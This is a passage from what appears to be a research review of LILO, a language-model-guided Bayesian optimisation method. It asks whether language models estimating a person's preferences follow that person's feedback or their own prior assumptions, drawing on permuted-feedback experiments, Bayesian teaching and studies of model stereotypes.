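Some runs included a note of background knowledge to guide the first batch of designs. For DTLZ2, the researchers ranked 5,000 random designs by their true utility. The note gave either one design from the top 10% or ranges covering the middle half of the top 5%. For the car and thermal comfort problems, the note explained what the variables meant.

The notes produced much better first batches and better results overall. A conventional optimiser could not have used the explanations of the variables, such as a sentence about the thickness of a car door, unless somebody had first turned them into mathematics. But every note was accurate, and the one for the car cab also told the model that higher was better for every outcome. The experiment therefore shows how much correct knowledge helps, but not how much LILO would lose if the model's knowledge were wrong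 for this person.

### The best design tried may not be the one recommended

The main results give the true utility of the best design LILO has tried, but the person has to know which design that is to benefit from it. The engineer could not easily compare all her trained classifiers, so she would probably take the one the estimator ranked first.

A biased estimator can find a good design and then recommend a worse one, as with designs B and A in the earlier example. A graph of the best design tried so far would not show this, because it never goes down, however bad the later recommendations are.

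Kobalczyk and colleagues recognise the difficulty, and for some comparisons on DTLZ2 they also report the true utility of the design that the Gaussian process ranks first. Pairwise labels did better than scores from 0 to 1 on both measures. In another comparison, choosing which pairs to label by expected utility instead of at random made the estimator better at identifying the best design but hardly changed the best utility found. The main measure, the best utility found, therefore may not reflect a real difference in the quality of the estimates.

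### What the label accuracy shows

Label accuracy is a more direct test because it compares the language model's choices with the person's true utilities. The figures given earlier, 85 per cent at first and more than 90 per cent later, come from 16 runs of each DTLZ2 case.

The three cases have the same outcomes but different objectives, which strengthens the evidence that the model responded to feedback. With the piecewise linear utility, the most valuable change is to raise the first outcome to 1.0. With L1 distance, raising it above 0.8 makes the score worse. A model that always used the same ranking could not have done well on both objectives, and LILO improved steadily on both.

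But a model's world knowledge has very little bearing on DTLZ2, because nothing in its training suggests that y_2 matters more than y_3. The model may still have general habits, such as treating all outcomes as equally important or assuming that higher is better, and the second would cause errors with L1 distance. The bias that could affect the engineer comes from knowing what "accuracy" means and how often people care about it, so a model can't have that bias about y_2. The accuracy figure is also an average over the three utility functions, and it does not separate errors that favour a default from other errors.

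In the first version, the language model labelled each pair five times and the Gaussian process used all five labels, so 64 pairs gave 320 labels. Repeated labelling helps when the model is unsure, because its labels for a pair will differ. But if the model is relying on a fixed assumption, it will probably give the same label all five times.

A comparison of three estimators has the same limitation. Kobalczyk and colleagues replaced Llama-3.3-70B with Llama-4-Scout or with Qwen3-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba, again only on DTLZ2. The final scores were 0.69, 0.71 and 0.71 for L1 distance, 0.76, 0.75 and 0.73 for beta products, and 0.86 for all three with the piecewise linear utility. They conclude that LILO does not depend on a particular language model. The results support this conclusion for interpreting instructions about unnamed numbers, y_1 to y_4. The models' estimates might still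 differ on what makes a good car or a comfortable office, or they might all reflect the same wrong assumption.

### The people in these experiments want ordinary things

A model's world knowledge could have biased its estimates in the test cases with familiar outcomes, but in all of them the person wants what most people would want: lighter and safer cars, more comfortable rooms, and accurate, small and fast classifiers. A model with no information about the person would still get the direction of every preference right and would only have to learn the trade-offs.

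Some of the trade-offs are conventional too. In the piecewise linear version of the vehicle safety problem, the two crash measures have weights of 6 and 8 below the thresholds, and the reduction in mass has a weight of 2. Most people would also put safety ahead of reducing mass. In the car cab problem, the eleven weights below the thresholds range from 4.5 to 7.0, so a model that treated all the outcomes as equally important would be nearly right.

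One room could suit both the office worker and the athlete, so they may not be a better test, even though their standards differ. Both would give a room full marks on four outcomes if its draught risk were below 10 per cent, the temperature differed by less than 2.5 degrees between head and ankles, the radiant heat were nearly even, and the floor were at 21 degrees. The fifth outcome is the predicted percentage of people dissatisfied, which both want as low as possible. An estimator that ignored the person and aimed for ordinary comfort would still be aiming for a room that suited either of them.

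Their preferences conflict only when that room is unattainable. For example, the athlete may need a draught to keep cool, and an estimator biased against draughts would then make mistakes. The two people also had different clothing and activity levels, which changes f as well as g. So even if LILO chose different rooms for them, the difference might come from the physics rather than from what they said.

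The news-summary experiment has a similar weakness. LILO matched the strongest rival methods there, even when those methods received every comparison or exact score available in each round. But the simulated reader's utility gives a combined weight of 0.70 to how closely a summary's wording matches a reference summary, and the labelling prompt includes that reference. The language model could ignore the reader's feedback, choose whichever summary was closer to the reference, and probably still be right much of the time.

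Of the ten people, Edge and Research provide the best test for the bias. Both want the same four things, but Research gives accuracy nearly three times as much weight as Edge. If the model overvalues accuracy, its labels should be worse for Edge than for Research. Kobalczyk and colleagues could check this from their existing experiment by reporting label accuracy for each of the two. They added this pair after the first version, so the description of the bias as manageable was not based on it.

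That description covered only the paper's own experiments, and none of the results contradict it. LILO did well with different objectives and language models, but it has not been tested with a person whose wishes conflict with the model's priors.

### One model on both sides of the conversation

In the main experiments, Llama-3.3-70B both played the person and estimated the person's utility. The scores are not circular, because a formula determines the true utility and the model cannot change it. But the simulated person has to put the formula into words, and the estimator has to infer the preferences from those words. The model may understand its own words better than it would understand anyone else's.

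Suppose the person's formula penalises any latency above 20 milliseconds, and the simulated person writes that the classifier "has to feel instant". An estimator built on the same model that simulates the person may well take the phrase to mean about 20 milliseconds, while a human engineer might mean 100. The simulated person is also likely to leave out details that the model treats as obvious, and the estimator will then fill them in with the same assumptions, whereas a human might leave out different details.

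The model's assumptions can also affect the feedback itself. The simulated office worker asked for floor temperatures closer to a typical recommendation than to the wider range in the formula. The formula gives all of these temperatures full marks, so this shift towards typical values cannot show up in LILO's scores.

In the same conversation, the office worker chose between two rooms. The preferred room's worst feature was its radiant asymmetry (a difference in radiant heat between surfaces such as the ceiling and the floor). It was 17 degrees, not far from the 22 degrees that counts as unacceptable in the formula. The office worker had earlier called warmth from the ceiling really important, but did not mention it when explaining the choice. An estimator that relied on the explanation would misjudge what the office worker could tolerate.

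In the comparison of three estimators, Qwen3-14B interpreted a person played by Llama and did about as well on DTLZ2 as Llama itself. Shared priors between two copies of the same model therefore cannot explain LILO's success on those cases. But the opening messages there give thresholds and targets as numbers, which leaves little room for misinterpretation. Thermal comfort would be a harder test because its opening message is vague, but no published comparison uses a different estimator for it.

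### Evidence from people and from related systems

*LILO* leaves tests with human decision makers to future work, and no such follow-up seems to have appeared yet. The paper's first version mentions successful use at Meta, in online experiments that involved trade-offs between several measures. It gives no figures, so we can tell that people found the method useful, but not whether its estimates matched what they wanted.

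The closest study with people is *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (Niwa, Koyama and colleagues, 2025). It describes a system that helps web application designers choose settings such as font size. Bayesian optimisation generates several candidate designs. The designer may type a request, such as prioritising speed over accuracy, and a language model picks the candidate that fits it best and explains why. Designers felt more in control than with an optimiser that made all the decisions. Their results were as good as with an earlier system that let them rule out parts of the search space by hand, and the work took less mental effort.

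The study did not test whether the language model's choices drifted from the designers' requests towards its own assumptions. Drift would do less harm in this system than in LILO. The model influences which design to test next, but user tests measure how well the design performs, and the system does not combine speed and accuracy into a single utility. At the end, the designer sees the designs that offer the best available trade-offs and chooses one. A biased model could keep a good design from being tested, but the designer would still decide how to weigh speed against accuracy.

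*Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck et al., 2026) studied the choice of a rented home, where the outcomes have obvious meanings. A language model interviews the user, and the system turns the interview into a starting estimate of the user's preferences. On data from two major European cities, weights set directly by the language model did worse than a fixed prior that ignored the interview. Priors that used the language model's output probabilistically did better, with a 25 per cent improvement in pairwise accuracy. This suggests that a language model's direct judgement of a user's priorities can be worse than no personal information. The result does not establish why, since the model might have replaced the users' priorities with its own, or it might just be bad at turning words into numbers.

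### The missing experiment

*Prior or Feedback?* (2026), a study of a language model that adapts neural networks to scientific problems, distinguishes between evaluating a system's output and intervening to find out what its decisions depend on. LILO's main results are evaluations of output. To detect bias, an experimenter would have to change what the model knows about the outcomes while keeping the outcomes and the person's preferences the same.

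The classifier problem would work well for this. One simulated person could be Edge, whose preferences are ordinary. Another could be an engineer who needs a large, slow classifier to test a phone's battery and cooling. She would say so plainly in her first message, so that the model had no good reason to think she had made a mistake. Half of the runs would use the real names of the outcomes. The other half would replace "latency" and "size" with y_1 and y_2 everywhere, including in the person's answers. The person would still ask for the same numbers to be high or low, but the model could no longer tell what they measured.

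Let M be the label accuracy with meaningful names and N the accuracy with neutral names. The harm done by the model's expectations is then

(N − M for the unusual person) − (N − M for the ordinary person)

Suppose accuracy with neutral names is 90 per cent for both people. With meaningful names, it rises to 94 per cent for Edge and falls to 78 per cent for the battery tester. The result is 12 − (−4), or 16 percentage points. The knowledge that helps the model with Edge would then be overriding what the battery tester said. If accuracy for the battery tester recovered after a few rounds, the prior would be fading as it should, but if it stayed at 78 per cent, the model would be replacing her objective.

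The experimenter should also count errors towards the default separately from errors away from it, because overall accuracy combines them. Among 1,000 random pairs of designs, the engineer and the default from the earlier example would agree on 656, where any error is away from the default, and disagree on 344, where any error is towards it. An estimator that used her weights but erred at random on one pair in ten would make about 66 errors in the first group and 34 in the second. One that made no random errors but gave the default a share of 0.31 would also be right about 90 per cent of the time, but all of its roughly 100 errors would be in the second group.

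A higher error rate in the second group doesn't prove bias, because those pairs tend to be close calls for the engineer, and even an unbiased estimator would make more errors on them. The experimenter should compare pairs with similar gaps in utility and check whether the difference in error rates shrinks when the names are neutral. The experimenter could find the model's default by asking it to label the pairs before it sees any feedback.

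A different language model should play the person in some of the runs. Two people, two sets of names and two models playing the person make eight combinations. At 32 runs each, the experiment would take 256 runs, fewer than the 320 that *LILO* needed for its ten test cases. *LILO*'s code is public, so other researchers could also run this experiment.

Testing with human participants would be more convincing but take more work. Each run requires at least sixteen answers, so 32 runs for each combination of person and set of names would require more than 2,000. A smaller study could assign people an unusual goal and let them explain it in their own words, which would at least show whether LILO interprets people's answers as well as it interprets Llama's. In any version, the main result should be the true utility of the design LILO recommends.

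## Do models follow feedback or what they already believed?

Researchers have run simpler experiments of this kind on language models that plan laboratory work, altering the results a model sees and checking whether its later choices change. Older models did as well with shuffled results as with true ones. Several models from 2026 do use the results, but most of their success comes from what they knew beforehand. These experiments concern f, how options lead to outcomes. For feedback about g, what a person values, the clearest evidence comes from a task in which models learn an air traveler's preferences from the traveler's choices. Most models learned little from the choices, but training them on predictions from a Bayesian calculation closed much of the gap between them and that calculation.

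### What shuffling isolates

Suppose the engineer let a language model choose her designs directly. Its prompt lists the 12 designs she has trained and the latency of each, and three of them are fast. In a permuted-feedback test, an experimenter keeps the 12 designs and the 12 latencies but deals the latencies out again at random, so a slow design may appear with a fast design's result. The true history is

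(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ)

and the shuffled history is

(x₁, y_π(1)), (x₂, y_π(2)), …, (xₙ, y_π(n))

where x is a design, y is a result and π is a random reordering of the numbers from 1 to n. The prompt still has the same length, the same designs and the same three fast results. The model can no longer tell which designs produced them.

A model that chooses from its prior alone will do equally well with either history. One that learns from the results will do worse with the shuffled history, because it will look for more designs like those that falsely appear fast. Let T be the number of good designs it finds with true results, S the number with shuffled results, and Z the number with no results at all. Then

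T − Z = (T − S) + (S − Z)

The permuted-feedback test measures T − S, the difference between performance with true results and performance with shuffled ones. This combines the help from true results with the harm from false ones. The benefit of real feedback to the engineer is T − Z, where Z is performance with no results, so an experiment should also include runs without results.

A model that scores the same with true and shuffled results gains nothing from knowing which design produced which result. It does not necessarily ignore the results, since it might react to them haphazardly, proposing different designs after every shuffle and finding equally few good ones each time.

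### From no benefit to a large one

*BioDiscoveryAgent* (2024) describes an agent that helps biologists decide which genes to switch off. A language model reads the results so far and picks the next batch of genes, without a Gaussian process or an acquisition rule. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent beat Bayesian optimisation by an average of 21 per cent across six datasets. This improvement might have come from learning from the results, or just from the model's prior knowledge of genes.

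Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) ran the permuted-feedback test on this agent in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*. (This is not the Gupta of the coin-flip study.) Their datasets record the effect of switching off each of more than 18,000 genes, and a hit is a gene whose effect exceeds a threshold. The model chose 128 genes in each of five rounds. In the shuffled runs, it saw permuted measurements and hit labels. The table gives the average number of hits over five runs, first with true results and then with shuffled ones.

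| Dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59.4, 57.6 | 39.4, 37.0 | 33.2, 29.0 |
| IFNG | 78.8, 79.4 | 44.0, 51.0 | 26.2, 32.4 |
| Carnevale | 43.8, 42.0 | 32.4, 31.6 | 27.2, 29.0 |
| Sanchez | 31.6, 33.8 | 23.2, 30.8 | 26.4, 24.2 |
| Sanchez Down | 51.8, 57.6 | 43.6, 45.0 | 26.0, 35.4 |

Shuffling lowered the number of hits in six of the fifteen comparisons and raised it in nine. On IL2, which concerns production of an immune signalling protein, 640 random choices would find roughly 23 of the 654 hits. Claude found more than twice as many, but needed only its knowledge of biology to do so.

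The results did contain useful information. A Gaussian process that used Llama's numerical representations of the genes found 147.8 hits on IL2, while the agent running on Llama found 39.4. On IFNG the Gaussian process found only 23 and the agent found 44, so the information was not always easy to extract. Gupta and colleagues report the same insensitivity on three tasks with molecules, where a hit is a molecule in the top tenth for a property such as solubility in water. Their finding is about an older generation of models, all from 2025 or earlier.

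A newer model did much better on a similar task. In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) used measurements from images of cells in which biologists had disabled one of about 8,000 genes. A hit was a gene whose loss significantly changed one feature of the cells, such as the brightness of the nucleus. The model chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds. The researchers studied ten features and ran each condition ten times per feature.

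| What the model saw | Hits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No results | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| Shuffled results | not run | 18.4 |
| True results | 21.8 | 29.3 |

Random choice found 11.0 hits and a Gaussian process found 19.5. On average, Sonnet 4.6 found 8.9 more hits with true results than with no results, and 10.9 more than with shuffled results. True results beat shuffled ones on all ten features. The model averaged 2.0 fewer hits with shuffled results than with none, which could be chance, but shuffled results clearly hurt on some features. On one, it found 17.0 hits with no results, 12.5 with shuffled results and 43.1 with true ones. False hits led it to spend its trials on gene families that had no real hits.

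Sonnet 4.5 gained only 1.7 hits from true results, which could be chance. When it was given results, 45 per cent of the genes it proposed were missing from the experiment's library, and the program replaced them with randomly chosen genes. The missing genes were real and came from the right families, so the model may have drawn the right lesson from the results but failed to act on it. The number of hits doesn't show whether it did that or ignored the results.

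Better models are the most obvious reason Wainrib and colleagues found an effect where Gupta and colleagues did not, but their experiments also differed in other ways. Ten rounds give a model nine chances to use earlier results, while five rounds give it four. In the cell images, related genes tended to be hits together, so one hit was a good clue to others. The program also counted the opening letters of successful genes' names and added the five most common to the prompt. Genes in a family often share those letters, so the model did not have to notice the pattern itself.

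### How much the results add

Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026, *Biology-in-the-loop*) tested a wider range of models on 20 gene screens, again with ten rounds of 100 genes. They removed the results instead of shuffling them, so the prompt listed the genes the model had already chosen but not which were hits. Missing results cannot mislead a model as false ones can, so this experiment measures T − Z.

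The main score is the number of hits a model finds divided by the number that random choice would find, so random choice scores 1. The researchers ran five models with and without the hit labels, and all five scored lower without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 4.71 to 4.38, Claude Opus 4.8 from 3.86 to 3.55, and Qwen3.6-27B from 2.65 to 2.32. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 lost similar amounts. Without the labels, the models still kept between 80 and 91 per cent of their advantage over random choice.

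The hit labels raised these models' scores by 8 to 14 per cent, while true results raised Sonnet 4.6's score on the cell images by 44 per cent. The choice of screens probably explains some of the difference. Edwards and colleagues kept only screens where a language model could predict some of the hits from a description that named the cell type, drug and dose. A model that already expects the right genes has less to learn from the results, so a small gain does not by itself show that the model neglects them.

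Stronger evidence that Gemini neglected feedback is that another system got better results from the same screens. When a network trained on 1,349 earlier screens took over from Gemini after three rounds, the score rose from 4.71 to 5.67. Some of that gain may come from the network's training on the earlier screens rather than from better use of the new results.

Repeated feedback may add nothing detectable when each round brings few measurements. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) had the language model Opus 5 manage a program that predicts how well variants of a protein work. The program started with 96 measurements and gained 96 more in each of six rounds. In one condition, the model read a report every round, revised the program's settings and influenced which variants to measure. In another, the model read one report in the first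 round and recommended settings, which the program then kept while retraining on new measurements.

Reading every report changed the study's main measure of accuracy, a transformed rank correlation, by −0.011, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.028 to 0.007. For comparison, the model's edits raised that measure by 0.043 when the program chose its measurements at random. The interval includes a small benefit from repeated feedback, and Zeng and Luo do not conclude that the two conditions are equivalent. The experiment does not compare feedback with the prior alone, because the model had seen a report on the first 96 measurements before it made its single recommendation.

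### What changes a single decision

A search's final score combines many decisions, so *Prior or Feedback?* examines them one at a time. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose twelve settings for adapting a neural network to a physical equation, with 20 trials per search. Before the first trial, the researchers gave it a description of one of two equations, or no description. They paired each description with both equations, so the description was sometimes false.

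The median learning rate in the first proposal was 0.001 when the text described the advection equation, and 0.0005 when it described Burgers' equation or when there was no text. The equation the network actually had to solve made no difference. The description alone therefore doubled the learning rate, although none of the other eleven settings changed detectably. In the typical search, the model's first proposal did better than 92 per cent of random settings.

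To test the effect of feedback, the researchers returned to points in the middle of past searches, reassigned the scores among the settings already tried, and asked the model for the next proposal again. As a control, they changed only how the scores were written, for instance from 0.0129 to 1.29e-2. The control had no effect beyond the usual variation between answers to the same prompt. Reassigning the scores changed the next proposal in all 18 searches, typically by about as much as switching one setting from one category to another. The setting for how many steps ahead the network predicts in training changed in 50 per cent of proposals, compared with 14 per cent when the model answered the same prompt again.

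This design can detect a response that leaves the final score unchanged, which a count of hits would miss. But it cannot show whether the new proposal is any better suited to the scores the model received. The researchers acknowledge this and do not claim that the response was rational.

### Responding by the right amount

The engineer's choices between designs A and B show why the size of the response matters. In that example, the prior gives nine in ten engineers a heavy weight on accuracy, and each choice of the faster design multiplies the odds that she is a speed type by about eight. An estimator that responds too weakly or too strongly can be described by one extra number, k:

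new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^k

The likelihood ratio is the factor of about eight. An estimator that follows Bayes' rule has k = 1. One with k = 0 ignores her choices, one with k between 0 and 1 updates too little, and one with k above 1 updates too much. The table shows how w, the default's share of the estimate, changes as she keeps choosing the faster design. The label changes from A to B once w falls below 0.38.

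| k | w after 1 choice | w after 2 | w after 3 | Choices needed to change the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | never |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 |

With enough runs, a permuted-feedback test would distinguish the estimator with k = 0 from the other three. It would not show that the estimator with k = 0.25 keeps choosing A long after the engineer has given enough evidence for B, or that the estimator with k = 2 switches to B too soon. If the prior is accurate, 53 per cent of engineers who pick the faster design the first time are accuracy types who made a slip, and the estimator with k = 2 would choose B for all of them after that one pick.

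*BayesBench* (June 2026) reports that small models update too little on new evidence and that large ones can update too much. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that larger models tend to update more coherently, but that doesn't necessarily mean they update by the right amount. LILO's labels became more accurate over its early rounds, which shows a response to feedback, but nobody has compared the size of that response with a Bayesian standard.

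To measure k, an experimenter has to know the likelihood ratio. The ratio is straightforward to calculate for simulated people whose preferences follow a known formula, but in a gene screen, nobody can calculate exactly how much one hit should raise the chance of another.

### Learning a flyer's preferences

Qiu and colleagues built their flight task so that they could make that calculation. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. Each simulated flyer gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and the utility of a flight is

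u(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ + θ₄x₄

where x₁ to x₄ are the four features and θ₁ to θ₄ the flyer's weights. There are 625 combinations of weights, or 624 without the flyer who cares about nothing. The model has to infer these weights from the flyer's choices alone. After each of the five rounds, the researchers test it on 100 new sets of three flights.

After each choice a flyer makes, the exact Bayesian calculation used as the reference rules out the sets of weights that would have led to a different choice. Its early recommendations are often wrong because a single choice fits many sets of weights, but no method could be expected to do better with the same information. The researchers also asked human participants to recommend flights to 48 of the simulated flyers.

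| Who recommends | Correct after 1 choice | Correct after 5 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian reference | 58% | 81% |

Llama 3 70B, an earlier model from the same family as the one in LILO's main experiments, improved the most, but after five choices it was only as accurate as the reference was after one. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor presenting the flights as plain numbers helped much. These models are now old, so the table is weak evidence of how today's best models would do.

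Qiu and colleagues also tested the models with 500 real people, who stated their preferences and then chose from five sets of three flights. The original models now did well from the start, but they still did not improve between rounds. Most participants wanted ordinary things, such as a cheaper flight, so guesses from the prior were usually good even though the models had learned almost nothing about any one participant. This failure to learn was easier to see with the simulated flyers because they were as likely to want long, expensive flights as short, cheap ones.

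### Training on educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models on examples of the flight task. One set of examples came from an oracle that always recommended the flight the flyer would choose. The other came from the Bayesian reference, including its mistakes, and they call training on it Bayesian teaching. The table gives accuracy after five choices, when the Bayesian reference reaches 81 per cent.

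| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the reference's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The reference makes mistakes and the oracle doesn't, but the reference is the better teacher because its answers depend only on choices the model has also seen. By imitating those answers, the model can learn how to get from choices to a recommendation, and how far to trust a conclusion based on one or two choices. In the first round, the model cannot work out why the oracle's answer is correct, because the conversation contains no information about what the flyer wants.

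The trained models also became more sensitive to how informative a choice was. If two flights differ only in price, choosing the cheaper one is strong evidence of the flyer's attitude to price. If they also differ in duration and stops, the choice is much weaker evidence. The original Gemma did not respond to this difference, but both trained versions did, and the one trained on the reference's guesses responded considerably more.

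Some of this ability carried over to other tasks. Gemma's accuracy at recommending hotels, a task it had not seen in training, was 37 per cent before training, 53 per cent after training on correct answers and 66 per cent after Bayesian teaching. On a shopping task with real products, the figures were 54, 61 and 73 per cent. The shopping result is more useful for someone like the engineer, whose utility function is unknown, because an exact Bayesian reference for that task would be hard to write.

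With human flyers, the trained models improved over the rounds, and Bayesian teaching again worked better than training on correct answers. But models trained with Bayesian teaching clearly beat the originals in only some of the three model families. Among participants whose choices always matched their stated preferences, the model with Bayesian teaching did much better than the original.

The Bayesian reference did worse with human flyers than the models trained to imitate it. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the models' greater tolerance of inconsistent choices. Another possible reason is that the reference started with no prior information about what flyers usually want, while the models may have retained some from before this training. If so, the models combined prior information with feedback better than the reference did.

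### Where the evidence gets lost

A model can fail to follow feedback by drawing the wrong conclusion about a person, or by drawing the right one and not using it. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked for both failures inside the three versions of Gemma 2 9B. They fitted linear probes, which are simple formulas for recovering the reference's current beliefs about the flyer from the activity in one layer of the network. They found no sign of those beliefs in the original model, but could recover them from the middle layers of both trained versions, more accurately in the version with Bayesian teaching.

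The researchers then put the decoded beliefs into the standard formula for choosing a flight and compared the result with the model's own recommendation. For the version trained with Bayesian teaching, agreement with the reference rose only from 84 to 86 per cent, so the model was using almost everything the probes could decode. For the version trained on correct answers, agreement rose from 69 to 78 per cent, so that model had information about the flyer that its recommendations did not reflect.

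The researchers also changed the models' beliefs directly, by replacing part of their internal activity with a pattern typical of a particular preference, such as a liking for low prices. The recommendation should then change if the new preference favours another flight, and otherwise stay the same. Counting both kinds of case equally, the version with Bayesian teaching responded correctly 77 per cent of the time. The version trained on correct answers did so 52 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Its score rose to 61 per cent when the researchers gave it patterns from the model with Bayesian teaching. Better beliefs helped, but it still used them less well than the model with Bayesian teaching did.

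Even the better model was not fully Bayesian. Both trained versions gave their top-ranked flight a higher probability than the reference did. A utility estimator with the same overconfidence would confidently label pairs of options that the person values almost equally. The probes may miss beliefs that the network spreads over many layers and words.

If the engineer's estimator has the second failure, telling it more about her preferences may not help, because the labels don't reflect what it has already learned. A possible remedy is to separate estimating the preferences from using them. Qiu and colleagues asked their models to rate a flyer's preferences from 1 to 5, then calculated the recommendation from the ratings, which generally worked better than asking the models for a recommendation. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a model to do both steps in order. In its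 film-recommendation task, the model learns to write down its estimate of the user's eight weights and the utility of every candidate film under those weights, then recommend the film with the highest utility. The user could object to a weight, and anyone could check whether the recommendation follows from the listed utilities.

These methods depend on knowing how likely a person with given preferences is to make each choice. But the engineer gives LILO sentences, and no exact formula exists for the share of speed types or of accuracy types who would write "speed matters to me far more than accuracy". An experimenter would have to estimate those shares from examples of how people describe what they want, and any error would carry over to the standard for how far the model's estimate should move.

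## Whose preferences fill the gaps in what a person says?

Suppose the engineer writes that speed matters more to her than accuracy. That seems to settle the choice between design A, the more accurate one, and design B, the faster one, but it doesn't. A scores 0.4 higher for accuracy and 0.3 lower for speed. If accuracy has weight a and speed has weight 1 − a, the difference in utility is

u(A) − u(B) = 0.4a − 0.3(1 − a) = 0.7a − 0.3

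Her sentence implies only that a is below 0.5. B is better if a is below about 0.43, and A is better if a is between 0.43 and 0.5. If she had written that speed matters at least three times as much, a could be at most 0.25, so B would be better whatever its exact value.

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) treat a set of criteria as supporting a verdict if the same option wins under every weighting the criteria permit. If the winner depends on the weighting, any verdict needs a further premise. They call it "silent value completion" when a model names a winner without stating that premise.

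A language model might take the premise from its picture of a typical person, from an idealised rational chooser, or from its own leanings. Its verdict might also depend on something unrelated to preferences, such as which option comes first in the prompt. The source matters because the model should revise a belief about people once it learns that this person is different, while a leaning of its own might persist. An effect of presentation should change when someone reorders the options without changing their content.

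### The typical person

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had language models book hotel rooms for a user who had said nothing about what they wanted. Each language model made 240 choices, each between two rooms. The rooms differed in price and six other attributes. The researchers fitted a standard choice model to the answers. They then estimated how much extra the language model would spend to get an attribute by dividing that attribute's coefficient by the price coefficient and reversing the sign. The table compares some of these amounts, in Hong Kong dollars, with those from a 2015 study of people choosing rooms at a Hong Kong hotel.

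| Attribute | People | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 511 | 116 | 264 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 1,616 | 712 | 439 |

All three models gave less weight to the view than people did, and more to the club and cancellation. Reusens and colleagues use the human figures only as a reference point, since guests at one hotel may not resemble travellers in general. But the models also differ from one another, so if each was predicting what a typical guest wants, at most one can be right about cancellation. Llama 3.3 70B, which interprets people's feedback in LILO's main experiments, is furthest from the human figure for cancellation.

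Some of the excess came from the prompt's wording, which described the club at length and mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails. Without that description, the amount Llama would spend on the club fell from $1,874 to $864. Part of the drop is reasonable because breakfast has value, but the researchers suspect that the model also gives more weight to options with longer descriptions.

The models' choices changed sharply when the prompt described the user. For a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini chose the cheapest room every time, and the other two models did so in more than 95 per cent of pairs. This is weak evidence of stereotyping, because the prompt asked for the cheapest possible travel and any two rooms with different prices were at least 400 Hong Kong dollars (about 50 US dollars) apart. For a business traveller, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for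 club access rose to 92,562 dollars, compared with 513 for business guests in the human study. The prompt said that the company would pay for everything, so price hardly affected the choice. The estimate is calculated by dividing by the price coefficient, and a coefficient close to zero makes it enormous.

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) reports a clearer stereotype. When the researchers changed the decision maker in a dating scenario from a man to a woman, GPT went from choosing a partner for physical attractiveness to choosing one for financial success. It gave compatibility as the reason, so a user who read the explanation would not have learned that gender had changed the choice.

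Such defaults are more wrong for some people than for others. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) compares three models' predictions with individuals' survey answers. On one question, labeled VAXSAFE, the average error was 0.61 for Democrats and 0.86 for Republicans with GPT-5.4-mini, 0.60 and 1.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.58 and 1.23 with Gemini 3 Flash. Because the models were predicting people's answers, these errors are mistaken beliefs about those people, not preferences of the models. The larger errors for Republicans need not come from a stereotype, since any forecaster would make larger errors about Republicans if their answers vary more.

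The typical person a model imagines can also be unlike most people. In *Tastes without distinction* (2026), models played survey respondents and reported which of 17 music genres they liked. OpenAI's model overestimated the share of the population that likes a genre for 10 of the 17, Anthropic's for 13 and DeepSeek's for 14. Underestimates were rarer and smaller. An estimator with this bias would expect the engineer to be satisfied with designs she would reject.

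Even accurate knowledge of other people's judgements can be a poor substitute for the person's own. Pan and colleagues show this without a language model, using data in which four people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers. Each person judged which answer was more helpful, more truthful and less harmful, and which was better overall. The researchers predicted the overall choice with a rule that named a winner only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The rule contradicted the person's overall choice in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6 per cent) when it used their own judgements of the criteria, and in 780 cases (28.8 per cent) when it used the average judgements of the other three people. Using one other person's judgements instead of the average led to about as many contradictions, so averaging was not the cause.

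A fair test of an estimator therefore has to look at cases where the person disagrees with everyone else. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) does this for models that predict an individual's ratings from examples of that individual's earlier ones. A method that always predicts the consensus scores zero on such cases. The study also calculates

lift = P(model departs | person departs) − P(model departs | person conforms)

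where "departs" means giving a rating that differs from the consensus. If a model departs on 30 per cent of the items where the person does, and on 10 per cent of the others, the lift is 20 percentage points. A model that departs at random has a lift of zero. All four models in the study departed more often when the person did, and tended to depart in the same direction. But their overall accuracy was only about what one would get by always predicting the person's most frequent rating.

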